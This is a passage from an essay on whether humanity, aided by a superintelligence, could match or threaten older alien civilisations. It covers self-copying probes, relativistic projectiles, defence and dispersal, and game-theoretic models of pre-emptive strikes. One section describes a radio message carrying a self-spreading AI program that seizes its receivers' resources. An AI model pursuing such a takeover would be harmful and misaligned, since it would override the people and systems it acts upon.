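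Once the designers are clever enough, the time that industry takes to double therefore matters more than how clever they are. Human industry doubles slowly, in part because its workers take about 20 years to grow up and train. Machines that could mine and refine materials and assemble copies of themselves would remove that limit.

### Six hours of sunlight

The best-known estimate of what such machines could do is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The paper examines what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy that humans could ever reach. It assumes that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can do any task that people can do. A superintelligence with robots would largely make the second assumption true.

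The project begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines turn it into mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, so the digging speeds up. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors are one third efficient, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, that half the material is usable, and that each batch takes five years to process and place. On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors provides enough energy in five years to lift the material for several hundred square kilometres more. After 31 years the collectors surround the Sun and Mercury is gone, most of it dismantled in the last four years.

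The length of the processing cycle is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If each batch took 50 years instead of five, the whole job would still take no more than about three centuries. Exponential growth makes up for a lot of inefficiency, but it requires machines that can build more of themselves from Mercury's rock without outside help, and nobody has built one yet.

Electromagnetic guns powered by the collectors then launch the probes. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that lands on an asteroid or planet and starts building. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate its mass at 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak tree, which makes more acorns. They take their cautious upper limit of 500 tonnes from a detailed design published in 1980.

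Most of a probe's launch mass is fuel for slowing down when it arrives. To stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light, a fission rocket would have to weigh about 31 tonnes at launch. To stop it from 99 per cent of the speed of light, the rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter, so faster probes need better fuel. The last two columns of the table show how long the collectors would have to devote all their power to the launches.

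| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes | Time with a 30 g replicator | Time with a 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

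The six hours in the title is the time the Sun takes to supply the energy in the fusion case, but the collectors take decades to build, and the probes take up to billions of years to arrive.

Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram is like being next to an exploding grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is $e^{dA\rho}$, where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the probe's cross-section and $\rho$ the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant targets this is about 31, which they round up to 40. Because the density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the number to more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They concede that this much dust would make it hard to get beyond our small group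 of galaxies.

None of this affects the part of the plan that matters most for Case A, because intergalactic dust is not a problem for collectors around the Sun or for a probe that travels 50 light years.

### A head start in light years

Suppose two civilisations have both reached technological maturity, one a million years before the other. Both can build the same technology. But if the older one has been expanding at a tenth of the speed of light, its territory reaches 100,000 light years in every direction, far enough to cross the Milky Way. The newcomer, with only one star, can make equally good ships, but the older civilisation can make billions of times as many.

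A newcomer that starts to expand at the same speed never gets that time back. If the two begin a distance $D$ apart, the older one starts $T$ years earlier and both spread at speed $v$, they meet at a distance of

$$\frac{D - vT}{2}$$

from the newcomer's home. If $D$ is less than $vT$, the older civilisation has already arrived before the newcomer starts. With a million-year lead at a tenth of light speed, this happens to everyone within 100,000 light years.

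The head start would matter less and less if space were endless and nobody else lived in it. After 100 million years of growth, a million-year lead would mean only about 3 per cent more volume. But the newcomer can't expand into territory that somebody else holds, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of range. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe that leaves today at half the speed of light can reach galaxies that are now up to about 4 billion light years away, and one that leaves later will reach fewer.

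### Matching Case A

Case A has stayed near its own star. If that star is like the Sun, collectors around the Sun would give humanity about as much energy as Case A could have. A mature humanity would then have the same technology and energy supply, so it could match Case A despite starting a million years later. If humanity settled other stars while Case A stayed at home, humanity would become stronger.

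The match might not be exact. Case A could have spent its extra million years stockpiling antimatter or other concentrated fuel, or hiding machines near Earth. It could also stop being quiet and expand, since it presumably has the ability. It would see the first collectors around the Sun 50 years after they went up, so it could start only 50 years behind humanity.

Size would matter less between these two than between Case B and humanity, because 50 light years is a short distance. Crossing it at a tenth of light speed takes 500 years. Two civilisations that began expanding within a century of each other would divide the surrounding stars almost evenly.

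### Falling short of Case B

Suppose Case B began expanding 600 million years ago from a galaxy 600 million light years away, at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, its border is now 300 million light years from us. At the galaxy density in the model by Hanson and colleagues, Case B already holds about 230,000 galaxies.

If humanity set out today at the same speed, it would meet Case B's border 150 million light years from Earth, and would by then hold around 28,000 galaxies. Case B would have spread three times as far from its own home, so it would hold about 27 times the volume. Equal technology would not make them equal in overall power, and a superintelligence couldn't change this unless it found a way to travel faster.

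Humanity could be much weaker than Case B as a whole and still might match it at the border where they met. Reinforcements from Case B's home galaxy would take 900 million years to arrive, so for a long time each side would have to rely on what it could gather nearby. Nearby regions of equal size on either side of the border would contain roughly the same number of galaxies.

### How soon loud civilisations would meet

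The figures for Case B come from an example. To estimate how such meetings would go in general, Hanson and colleagues need three inputs.

The first is the number of "hard steps", the very unlikely developments that must happen in evolution before a planet has an advanced civilisation. The chance that a planet completes $n$ hard steps in time $T$ grows as $T^n$, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell usually needs several rare mutations before it becomes cancerous. From the timing of events in Earth's history, Hanson and colleagues put $n$ between 3 and 12, with 6 as their middle estimate.

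This makes humanity look strangely early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long, so their planets would have far more time to complete the steps to advanced life. Most of it should therefore appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by arguing that a young species has to appear before loud civilisations fill the universe.

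Their second input is today's date, which they treat as a typical time for a loud civilisation to begin. They use it to estimate how often such civilisations appear. The third input is the speed of expansion, which they put at more than half the speed of light because the sky looks empty.

The model then implies that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. With six hard steps and expansion at half light speed, our descendants would have around a 1 per cent chance of meeting another civilisation within 20 million years, a 25 per cent chance within about 490 million years, and a 75 per cent chance within 2.2 billion. With twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of light speed, the times for a 25 and a 75 per cent chance fall to about 190 million and 880 million years.

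The model gives every loud civilisation the same speed, so it assumes equal technology. The civilisations still end up with very different amounts of territory, and the earliest tend to have the most. Rivals also greatly reduce how much territory a newcomer can hope to gain. Armstrong and Sandberg counted 116 million galaxies within reach at half the speed of light, assuming no rivals. That is about four times the most that any loud civilisation ends up with in the model, even though Hanson and colleagues also count smaller galaxies.

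Much of the case for loud civilisations rests on the claim that we are early. Our being early needs much less explanation if there were very few hard steps and planets of small stars can't support advanced life. If machines expand quietly, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests, the model still limits how common expanding civilisations can be, but we can no longer infer their speed from the empty sky.

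The model also makes Case A look unlikely. Hanson and colleagues assume that loud civilisations grow out of quiet ones. At their middle estimate, we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to be active in our galaxy today only if there are more than ten million quiet ones for every one that becomes loud. This assumes that quiet civilisations last a million years. If they last much longer, the required number falls but stays above about ten thousand. So on this model, if humanity has a reasonable chance of spreading across galaxies, it is unlikely that a quiet neighbour lives 50 light years away, or anywhere in our galaxy.

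### If technology levels off early

The catch-up argument assumes that the limits of physics are far above present technology. The astronomer Robin Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suspects that the practical limits are much closer. His view, which he calls "radical mundanity", assumes that technology levels off not very far above ours, without another leap as large as electricity, and that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations at about that level. Since these civilisations would probably last much longer than the few centuries humans have had advanced technology, nearly all would already have reached the plateau.

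On this view, humanity could become the near-equal of an older civilisation through ordinary research, without a superintelligence. The older civilisation would also gain little territory by being first. Corbet imagines 100,000 civilisations in the galaxy, each of which might send out self-copying probes at a thousandth of the speed of light. After about 1.9 million years, when its probes had travelled 1,800 light years, a civilisation would have met 100 others much like itself. He suggests it would then stop, because further meetings would be dull and the probes might turn dangerous. Each civilisation would explore only about a thousandth of the galaxy, so civilisations with equal technology would have nearly equal power.

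Corbet calls his figure of 100,000 civilisations somewhat arbitrary. It is roughly the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between a single civilisation and one for every star that isn't a red dwarf. If it were right, the chance of a neighbour as close as the one in Case A would be about 1 in 200.

As evidence for a plateau, Corbet cites the slowing growth of computer power, a fall in American energy use per person since 1979, and research suggesting that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive. He also doubts that new discoveries, about dark matter for example, would lead to new technologies. He thinks a sudden leap in machine intelligence may never happen, and that if it did, it would change the virtual world far more than the physical one.

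The trends in papers and patents are weak evidence about the limits of technology. They show how quickly humans have been making discoveries, and a superintelligence might change that pace. Energy use per person in one rich country is also weak evidence of what a civilisation could use if it had a reason to. Corbet's doubts about new physics are a better argument, but Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors require no new physics, just mirrors, mining machines and a great deal of automation.

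If technology levels off early, the obstacle is probably engineering. Perhaps no machine can copy itself from raw rock, or keep working for the thousands of years that a slow trip between stars takes. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that such a limit is possible, but note that it would have to apply to every species and every method. Living things already copy themselves from simple materials, so it is hard to believe that self-copying machines are impossible. But there is no similar example in nature of a complex machine that crosses interstellar space and still works when it arrives.

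## What harm could humanity then do to a distant civilisation?

If engineers overcome those obstacles, and a superintelligence builds collectors around the Sun and machines that can cross interstellar space, humanity could affect places it can now only observe. It would be dangerous to another civilisation if it could reach that civilisation and do more damage than its inhabitants could withstand.

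This threshold matters much more than the ratio of their overall power. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, but it has several dozen nuclear warheads and missiles that could probably carry them to American cities. It couldn't win a war against the United States, yet American governments treat it as a serious danger. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) applies the lessons of the Cold War to interstellar conflict and similarly suggests that a species may need only the capability to do harm to be a mortal threat to another civilisation.

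### One tonne at nine tenths of light speed

A spacecraft that can travel between stars within a human lifetime is a weapon even if nobody puts a bomb on board. An object of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy

$$E = (\gamma - 1)mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - (v/c)^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At everyday speeds this gives nearly the same answer as the familiar $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, but near the speed of light the energy grows without limit. According to *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), one kilogram at 30 per cent of light speed carries about as much energy as a million tonnes of TNT, the yield of a large nuclear weapon.

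A one-tonne object travelling at 90 per cent of light speed has a $\gamma$ of $1/\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 2.29. Its kinetic energy is 1.29 times $mc^2$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ joules, equivalent to 28 billion tonnes of TNT. Korhonen puts the world's nuclear stockpile at 6.5 billion tonnes.

One such projectile could devastate a country and perhaps ruin harvests around the world, but it probably wouldn't end a civilisation on a planet like Earth. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) put the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at around $10^{23}$ joules, more than 800 times as much as the projectile's. The ancestors of today's birds and mammals survived even that impact, without shelters or stored food.

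Humanity could send more than one projectile, but matching the asteroid's energy would take about 860 tonnes at this speed. Even with a perfectly efficient launcher, that would use all the energy humans now produce for about 160 years. Humanity is nowhere near able to do this today, but collectors that captured a third of the Sun's light would supply the energy in less than a thousandth of a second. The target's level of technology matters only if the target can stop the projectiles or survive them.

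A peaceful probe could do similar damage by accident. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probe weighs 35 tonnes at launch and travels at half the speed of light. If its braking rocket failed and the whole probe hit a planet, the impact would release as much energy as 116 billion tonnes of TNT. Anyone who saw it coming would have to guess whether it would brake.

Gas and dust between the stars may keep projectiles below 90 per cent of light speed. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) puts the safe limit within a galaxy at a $\gamma$ of 1.3, or about 64 per cent of light speed. Above that, collisions with hydrogen nuclei start to produce new particles. A projectile has no crew to protect, so it might tolerate a higher speed, although its guidance system would still have to work on arrival. At 64 per cent of light speed, a one-tonne projectile carries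 the energy of a little over 6 billion tonnes of TNT. An attacker could match the energy of a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed by sending about four times the mass.

### Harm without an attack

Humanity could also harm a neighbour just by taking things the neighbour wanted. If humans settled all the stars around Case A and turned the planets there into collectors, they would use up everything nearby that Case A might one day need, even without touching Case A itself.

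Even a quiet civilisation has at least one reason to care whether humans settle nearby stars. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that a species that spends almost all its resources on computing at home would still benefit from backups in other planetary systems, because a gamma-ray burst, a civil war or a failure of its own AI could destroy anything kept in one place. The backups would take only a tiny share of its resources. If humans already held the nearby stars, the civilisation would have to negotiate for room, fight for it or send its backups further away.

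Korhonen doubts that civilisations would often clash over resources. A species that can live aboard ships on long voyages has learned to recycle nearly everything, and asteroids and gas giants may offer it more than an inhabited planet would. He expects such species to have ample space for at least thousands of years. He makes an exception for a civilisation that grows exponentially and strips each star system as it goes. A superintelligence with self-copying machines could make humanity that exception, so whether his view applies to humanity would depend on what humans, or their machines, chose to do.

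Case B would lose territory that it has not yet reached. Humans would settle about 28,000 galaxies before the borders meet, and each is a loss to Case B if it wants as many galaxies as possible. If it mainly wants safety or knowledge, the loss may matter little to it.

Settlers can also do unintended damage. Korhonen mentions diseases and invasive species. A mining machine that reached Case A's system and kept copying itself would be much like an invasive species, except that it would compete for metal and sunlight.

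### Instructions in a signal

A radio message travels at the speed of light and costs far less than a fleet of probes. Alexey Turchin, who studies risks of human extinction, argued in *The Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI During SETI* (2018) that a message could carry harmful instructions. It might describe a simple computer and a program to run on it. If the program were a capable AI with the sender's goals, it could take over the receivers' resources and use them to send the message on to others.

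Turchin worried about humans receiving such a message, but a superintelligence on Earth could also send one. It would not need to be able to act at the destination, because the receivers would supply the hardware, energy and labour.

One objection is that the receivers have to choose to run the program. They could study it on paper, delete it, or run it on an isolated machine. No general method can predict what every possible program will do, so they might never be certain that a complicated one was safe, but they could refuse to run it while still unsure. An older civilisation has probably also had a long time to learn about dangerous software, including its own.

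The risk is greater where many groups can receive the message independently, since only one of them has to be careless. Case B, with hundreds of thousands of galaxies, would almost certainly include somebody willing to run the program. But the rest of Case B could respond to the resulting AI as they would to any other hostile power that had seized a few systems. A single mistake could be much worse for Case A, where everyone lives close together. Still, this route depends on the victim's cooperation at every step, so it is a poor reason to think humanity would be dangerous.

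### How much warning a defender gets

A projectile at 90 per cent of light speed would take about 55 and a half years to reach Case A, while the light from its launch would take 50. If Case A saw and recognised the launch, it would have about five and a half years to prepare.

A civilisation that missed the launch might have very little time to defend itself. Korhonen roughly estimated that a telescope with Hubble's sensitivity could detect the heat of an approaching probe at 10 to 20 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. A probe travelling at 12 per cent of light speed would give the defenders 12 to 24 hours' warning. A projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed, detected at the same distance, would give them only 9 to 18 minutes, because it would arrive soon after the light that revealed it.

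The difficulty of defending a planet against a projectile depends largely on the warning time. If the planet is Earth-sized, the defender has to shift the projectile's path by at most the planet's radius, about 6,400 kilometres. This takes a sideways push of 20 centimetres a second with a year's warning, but more than 10 kilometres a second with ten minutes' warning. A projectile with engines could correct for a small push, so the defender would also have to damage its sensors or use up its fuel. A mature civilisation could gain time by placing detectors far from its star, but it would have to build them before it knew about the threat.

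### Does attack or defence have the advantage?

In 2025 and 2026, writers on the long-term future disagreed about whether attackers or defenders would win a war in space. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, sets out the case for defence. It imagines two technologically mature civilisations 2.5 million light years apart, each holding a galaxy.

A laser beam would give no warning, but it could not change course, and by the time it arrived the attacker's information about the target would be five million years old. Projectiles could steer, but even at 90 per cent of light speed they might give the defender hundreds of thousands of years of warning. Ships carrying an invasion force would have to brake, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years. A defender who scattered its population among billions of habitats on randomly changing orbits could survive all these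 attacks, and the attacker would use more resources on the war than it could hope to gain.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts the conclusion but disputes much of the physics. For example, it points out that beams spread out over such distances, and that deflecting a projectile of a million tonnes would take about $10^{20}$ joules. But a projectile of that mass at 90 per cent of light speed carries about a million times more energy, so even on the critique's figures, deflecting it takes far less energy than launching it. A better objection is that the original argument finds a stalemate after assuming two equal sides, and a newcomer and an older species would rarely be equal.

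Case A is also 50,000 times closer than the neighbouring galaxy. An attacker on Earth would be aiming a beam with information that was only 100 years old by the time the beam arrived. If a habitat had changed its speed by one metre a second at the start of that period, it would be about 3 million kilometres from its expected position. In the neighbouring galaxy, the same change would put it about 160 billion kilometres away. An attacker could therefore find a scattered population more easily at 50 light years, but would still have a great deal of empty space to search.

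A planet can't dodge. At 50 light years, an array of mirrors about 90 kilometres wide could keep an infrared beam on a disc the size of Earth. A beam with half a billionth of the Sun's output would double the energy a planet like ours receives from its star, and if it stayed on long enough, the oceans would boil away. The defenders could put up a giant sunshade if they had the industry to build one in time. At this range, attackers seem to have a large advantage against planets and a much smaller one, if any, against moving habitats.

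### When dispersal works

If an attack destroys each of a civilisation's $N$ settlements independently with probability $p$, the chance that it destroys all of them is $p^N$. Even if each settlement has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, the attack would wipe out a civilisation with 100 settlements less than once in 30,000 tries.

The fates of a civilisation's settlements would not be independent if a threat could spread by itself. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, sorts threats by the size of civilisation they could end. A nuclear war or an asteroid threatens a species on one planet, and an exploding star threatens a civilisation that occupies a few neighbouring systems. But self-copying machines built to hunt down life could follow a civilisation across its galaxy. So could vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty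 space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.

Stone thinks that attackers would beat defenders at the limits of technology. Countries took centuries to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. A self-copying weapon could study each defence it met and redesign itself to get through. Stone admits that this is a minority view among the people he has discussed it with. One reader replied that a civilisation with even a single swarm of solar collectors is almost impossible to wipe out, unless our physics is badly wrong. Another reply suggests that if settlements flew apart at close to the speed of light, some could end up permanently out of reach.

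Self-copying weapons seem less decisive than Stone suggests. Defenders could copy their own machines just as fast and would already control the local matter and energy. This would not protect a civilisation with little industry outside its home system, but it should protect most of a large and watchful one. Vacuum decay, if it is possible, would beat any defence, but it would also destroy whoever started it, so only an accident or a suicidal attacker would set it off. Nobody knows whether any technology could trigger it. For billions of years, cosmic rays have collided at far higher energies than any human accelerator reaches, apparently without doing so.

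If threats of this kind are real, Case B would face them even without humanity. Stone argues that a civilisation with millions of independent star systems should expect one of them eventually to release something catastrophic. Humanity would add one more possible source to the huge number that Case B had itself created.

### Who would have reason to fear a newcomer

Humanity could gravely harm Case A if most of that civilisation's people and industry were on a few planets, because one attack could reach everything it values. Korhonen regards a civilisation with one or a few worlds as inherently vulnerable, and adds that it would know very little about the intentions of whoever it had detected.

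But Case A may have used its long head start to protect itself. Without leaving its planetary system, it might have spread its population over billions of space habitats, placed detectors far out in every direction, and buried copies of its records in distant comets. Humans might then kill a great many of its people without destroying the civilisation, and the survivors could strike back. From 50 light years away, humans might not be able to tell whether it had these protections.

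Case B has much less to fear. If humanity somehow destroyed one of Case B's galaxies at the border when the two met, Case B would still have about 750,000 others. A projectile aimed at its home galaxy, 600 million light years away, would take more than 650 million years to get there at 90 per cent of light speed. Humanity could take territory at the border by fighting over nearby galaxies or settling them first, but it could not threaten Case B's survival by any means that known physics clearly allows.

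A large civilisation could be vulnerable if it depended on a few exposed things. Reiss and Feng imagine one that spans the galaxy and lives aboard tens of thousands of ships, all travelling so close to the speed of light that clocks on board run 10,000 times slower. A 100-kilogram object floating in a ship's path would hit it with about as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. In a year of galactic time, the ship could shift its course by less than 50,000 kilometres. Humanity's rise from hunting and gathering to spaceflight would take about a year of ship time. A newcomer with a small fraction of this civilisation's power could therefore wreck its ships if it could predict their routes and put objects in their way. The ships could protect themselves by taking unpredictable routes.

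The civilisations with the most reason to fear humanity are therefore those that keep what they value in a few predictable places, as most small ones do. Case A could make itself safer by settling other stars, but it would then no longer be quiet, and its neighbours might start to worry about it.

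## Would a stronger civilisation strike before humanity caught up?

Suppose Case A, the quiet species 50 light years away, keeps most of what it values on a few planets. Humans with a superintelligence might one day be able to destroy it. Case A could wait to see how humans turn out, or attack while they are still almost helpless.

A preventive strike aims to stop a future threat. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, for example, to make sure that Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, never got any. A pre-emptive strike answers an attack that seems imminent, which is how Israel justified destroying the Egyptian air force in June 1967. If Case A attacked us now out of fear, the strike would be preventive, because humans currently can't hurt anyone 50 light years away.

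### The Dark Forest argument

The best-known argument for striking first comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). A sociologist in the novel compares the universe to a forest at night, full of hunters who shoot whatever they find. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Survival is the first need of every civilisation.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
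3. No civilisation can be sure what another intends, or what the other believes about its own intentions. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A weak civilisation may overtake a strong one in a technological explosion.
5. A civilisation that finds another should therefore destroy it at once, however weak or friendly it seems.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, distinguishes the Dark Forest hypothesis from an older idea in science fiction, that civilisations hide because a few killers are out there. Smith finds the older idea sensible. But even if civilisations have good reason to hide, that doesn't give them a reason to attack others.

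In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) rewrote the argument as a problem in game theory and checked the mathematics in Lean, a proof-checking language. The novel treats the claims about survival and finite matter as axioms, and Ou shows that they aren't enough to reach the conclusion. Two civilisations in a finite universe could put survival above everything and still live in peace if they could verify each other's goodwill, if some greater power punished aggressors, if strikes nearly always failed, or if they dealt with each other often enough that each could quickly punish a betrayal.

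To rule out these cases, Ou adds five conditions:

- Nobody can enforce agreements between civilisations.
- Messages reveal nothing about intentions, because a hostile civilisation would also claim to be peaceful.
- Signals travel no faster than light, so information is old and exchanges are rare.
- A civilisation's capability can grow explosively in less time than an exchange of messages takes.
- Striking first can improve the attacker's own chance of survival.

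Even with all five in place, Ou finds a much stronger case for hiding than for striking. Suppose broadcasting raises a civilisation's chance of being found by 1 in 1,000, and being found raises its chance of destruction by 1 in 100. Broadcasting then adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction. The civilisation should hide if it thinks extinction is more than 100,000 times as bad as giving up the benefits of contact and spending resources on concealment. This argument for hiding requires only that some hostile civilisations exist and that hiding works.

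Striking depends on more. In Ou's model, two civilisations have found each other and have equally good weapons. A strike destroys its target with probability $q$, and if it fails, the target strikes back. Striking first is better than waiting only if the chance $r$ that the other side will attack satisfies

$$r > 1 - q + \frac{K}{qM}$$

where $K$ is the cost of a strike and $M$ is the loss from extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the last term almost vanishes. But the rest of the threshold remains, so with strikes that work 70 per cent of the time, a civilisation should wait unless it puts the chance of being attacked above about 30 per cent.

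Ou also shows that, contrary to a common idea, the chain of suspicion need not make an attack almost certain. Suppose each side starts with a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. Because a peaceful side may also attack out of fear, the danger seems to rise to 19 per cent, then 27 per cent, and eventually to near certainty. But this assumes that some peaceful civilisations will attack however small the danger. If all of them wait until the danger passes 30 per cent, a 10 per cent danger provokes none of them, so it stays at 10 per cent.

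The premise that matter is finite does not appear in Ou's equations. A finite supply of matter might make hostility more likely, but the argument for striking depends on fear and on the quality of the weapons.

### A game of mutual fear

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are more pessimistic. They think that without a shared context, neither civilisation could reassure the other. Both could then fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks only because it fears that the other will. Both would prefer peace, but attacking is the "risk-dominant" choice, meaning that it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to attack or hold back. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that even spreading word of a neighbour's location would be dangerous.

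Some invented numbers show how such a trap can work. The table gives one side's payoff in each case.

| | The other side refrains | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It refrains | 4 | −100 |
| It strikes | 3 | 0 |

If the other side strikes with probability $s$, refraining is worth $4(1-s) - 100s$ on average and striking is worth $3(1-s)$. Refraining is better only if $s$ is below 1 in 101, so even a civilisation that prefers peace should attack if it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other will. The other side can make the same calculation, which gives each good reason to fear that the other will attack as a precaution.

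Nearly all of this depends on the zero in the bottom right corner, which is right only if a side can save itself by striking at the same time as its enemy. That was a reasonable assumption in the Cold War, because missiles could destroy other missiles in their silos within half an hour. A projectile from Earth would take decades to reach Case A and could not stop weapons already in flight. If both sides are destroyed when both strike, the zero becomes another −100. Striking then never does better than refraining, so the trap disappears.

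A strike protects the attacker if it lands before the other side has built its weapons. Fear is therefore a better reason to attack a neighbour that is still unarmed than one that can already retaliate.

The philosopher Steven Firth objects to the trap for a different reason. Brian Koberlein, who summarises Firth's paper in *Place Your Bets* (2023), explains that the trap arises because both sides put safety ahead of any possible reward. Firth thinks that two civilisations would know quite a lot about each other at first contact, because both evolved in the same physical universe and both must have learned to cooperate to develop technology. They would also know that they could gain a great deal by sharing their knowledge.

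In the invented game, raising the value of peace from 4 to 14 would make restraint the better choice as long as the chance of attack was below about 10 per cent. If the chance were 50 per cent, peace would have to be worth 103, about as much as a species would lose by being struck. Firth's argument is therefore more convincing for two species at a similar level than for Case A and humanity, since a species a million years ahead may have little to learn from us. Cooperation within a species is also weak evidence of how it treats others, since humans cooperate very well with one another and have still wiped out many other species.

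### When only one side can shoot

Unlike a player in the Hobbesian trap, the civilisation in Case A doesn't need to fear an attack from Earth this century. It could attack humanity now without risking immediate retaliation.

Ou ran a simulation with unequal civilisations. They appear at random times and places, grow, and sometimes jump to five times their previous capability. They learn how dangerous the universe is from the strikes they see, and decide whether to hide or attack using versions of the formulas above. Non-hostile civilisations attacked 68 per cent of those they found that were at least five times weaker than themselves, 1 per cent of their equals, and none that were stronger. Typically, 13 per cent of newcomers survived their first 100 steps.

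Removing every hostile civilisation barely changed how often civilisations attacked. A typical peaceful one still attacked 37 per cent of those it found, because getting rid of a weak neighbour took few resources and was almost certain to work. Removing the sudden jumps in capability had a larger effect, cutting the share attacked from 36 per cent to 18 per cent.

These results depend heavily on how much a strike would harm the attacker. Ou set that harm at one two-thousandth of the loss from extinction, and when Ou made it a hundred times higher, first strikes almost stopped. Nobody knows the real figure. The energy used would hardly matter to a mature civilisation with collectors around its star, but other harms could be much larger, including any guilt over killing billions of people. A strike might also alert civilisations that the attacker hasn't found, and Jebari and Asker (2024) argue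 in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that this risk could keep the peace.

### Scruples and uncertainty

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) tested how moral concern changes the decision to attack. Their simulation has two civilisations on a square map. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. More advanced civilisations can see and strike further. At each step one of the two, chosen at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. If the target is weaker and within range, the attack succeeds and sends the target back to the start of its development.

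A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one loses 0.1 points because it cares somewhat about the other's survival. Kuusela and Roy also varied how the civilisations reason. A simple reasoner assumes that the other side acts at random. A more sophisticated one assumes that the other side is a simple reasoner with its own goals and beliefs.

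In the most relevant experiment, the stronger civilisation has reason to think the weaker one will overtake it. The table shows what the stronger one did.

| The stronger civilisation | How often it attacked |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Always |
| Weakly universalist, assumes the other acts at random | More often, the surer it was of being overtaken |
| Weakly universalist, sure that the other is too | Never |
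| Weakly universalist, thinks the other is as likely as not to be selfish | Up to about 23 per cent of the time |

When the stronger civilisation knew that its neighbour had scruples, it had nothing to fear from being overtaken, because a weakly universalist neighbour would gain nothing by destroying a civilisation that could no longer threaten it. When there was an even chance that the neighbour was selfish, being overtaken could be fatal, and the stronger civilisation sometimes attacked first even if it disliked killing.

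The 23 per cent figure has a margin of error of almost 25 points, so it means little by itself. The pattern across the settings is more convincing. Attacks occurred at rates between 14 and 23 per cent in all four settings where the stronger side was most confident of being overtaken, but never in the eight where it thought it would probably not be.

Kuusela and Roy made several assumptions that favour attackers. Strikes arrive instantly and never fail against a weaker target. Each civilisation knows where the other is, neither can send a message, and nobody takes revenge. The civilisations' scruples are also mild, at 0.1 points, a tenth of what a civilisation loses when it is destroyed. A species that cared about others nearly as much as about itself would presumably attack less often, unless it was almost sure of being destroyed otherwise.

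Concern for others can also be a reason to attack. Baum and colleagues describe a universalist species, which values every civilisation equally, watching humanity's "rapid and destructive expansion on Earth" and worrying about where it will lead. If the species doubted that humans would change, it might destroy them to protect other civilisations. Baum and colleagues think it would be most likely to act early, because an expanding civilisation becomes harder to destroy. They suggest that humanity's expansion may only now be becoming noticeable from space, as greenhouse gases change the light that Earth sends out.

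They also give reasons for optimism. Aggression is risky, so species that keep starting fights may not last long, and an old species may have survived partly by giving up aggression. This argument is plausible for conflicts between equals but applies less to a strike against someone who can't hit back. A species may also be divided, as humans are, and an attack would need only the support of whichever group controlled the weapons.

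### Why a promise might not help

Humans could promise Case A that they would never use their future power against it. Political scientists who study preventive war have explained why such a promise may fail. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) begins with the puzzle that wars are destructive yet keep happening. If two sides know roughly how a war would end, they should be able to agree on a similar settlement without fighting.

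One reason they may fail is that a rising power cannot bind itself now not to use its strength later, which is known as the commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a costly fight, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed when this leads to war. The weaker side has to promise the stronger at least as much as the stronger could secure by fighting now. If the balance of power shifts far enough and fast enough, the weaker side is certain to want to break that promise later. The stronger side can foresee this, so it fights while it still has the advantage.

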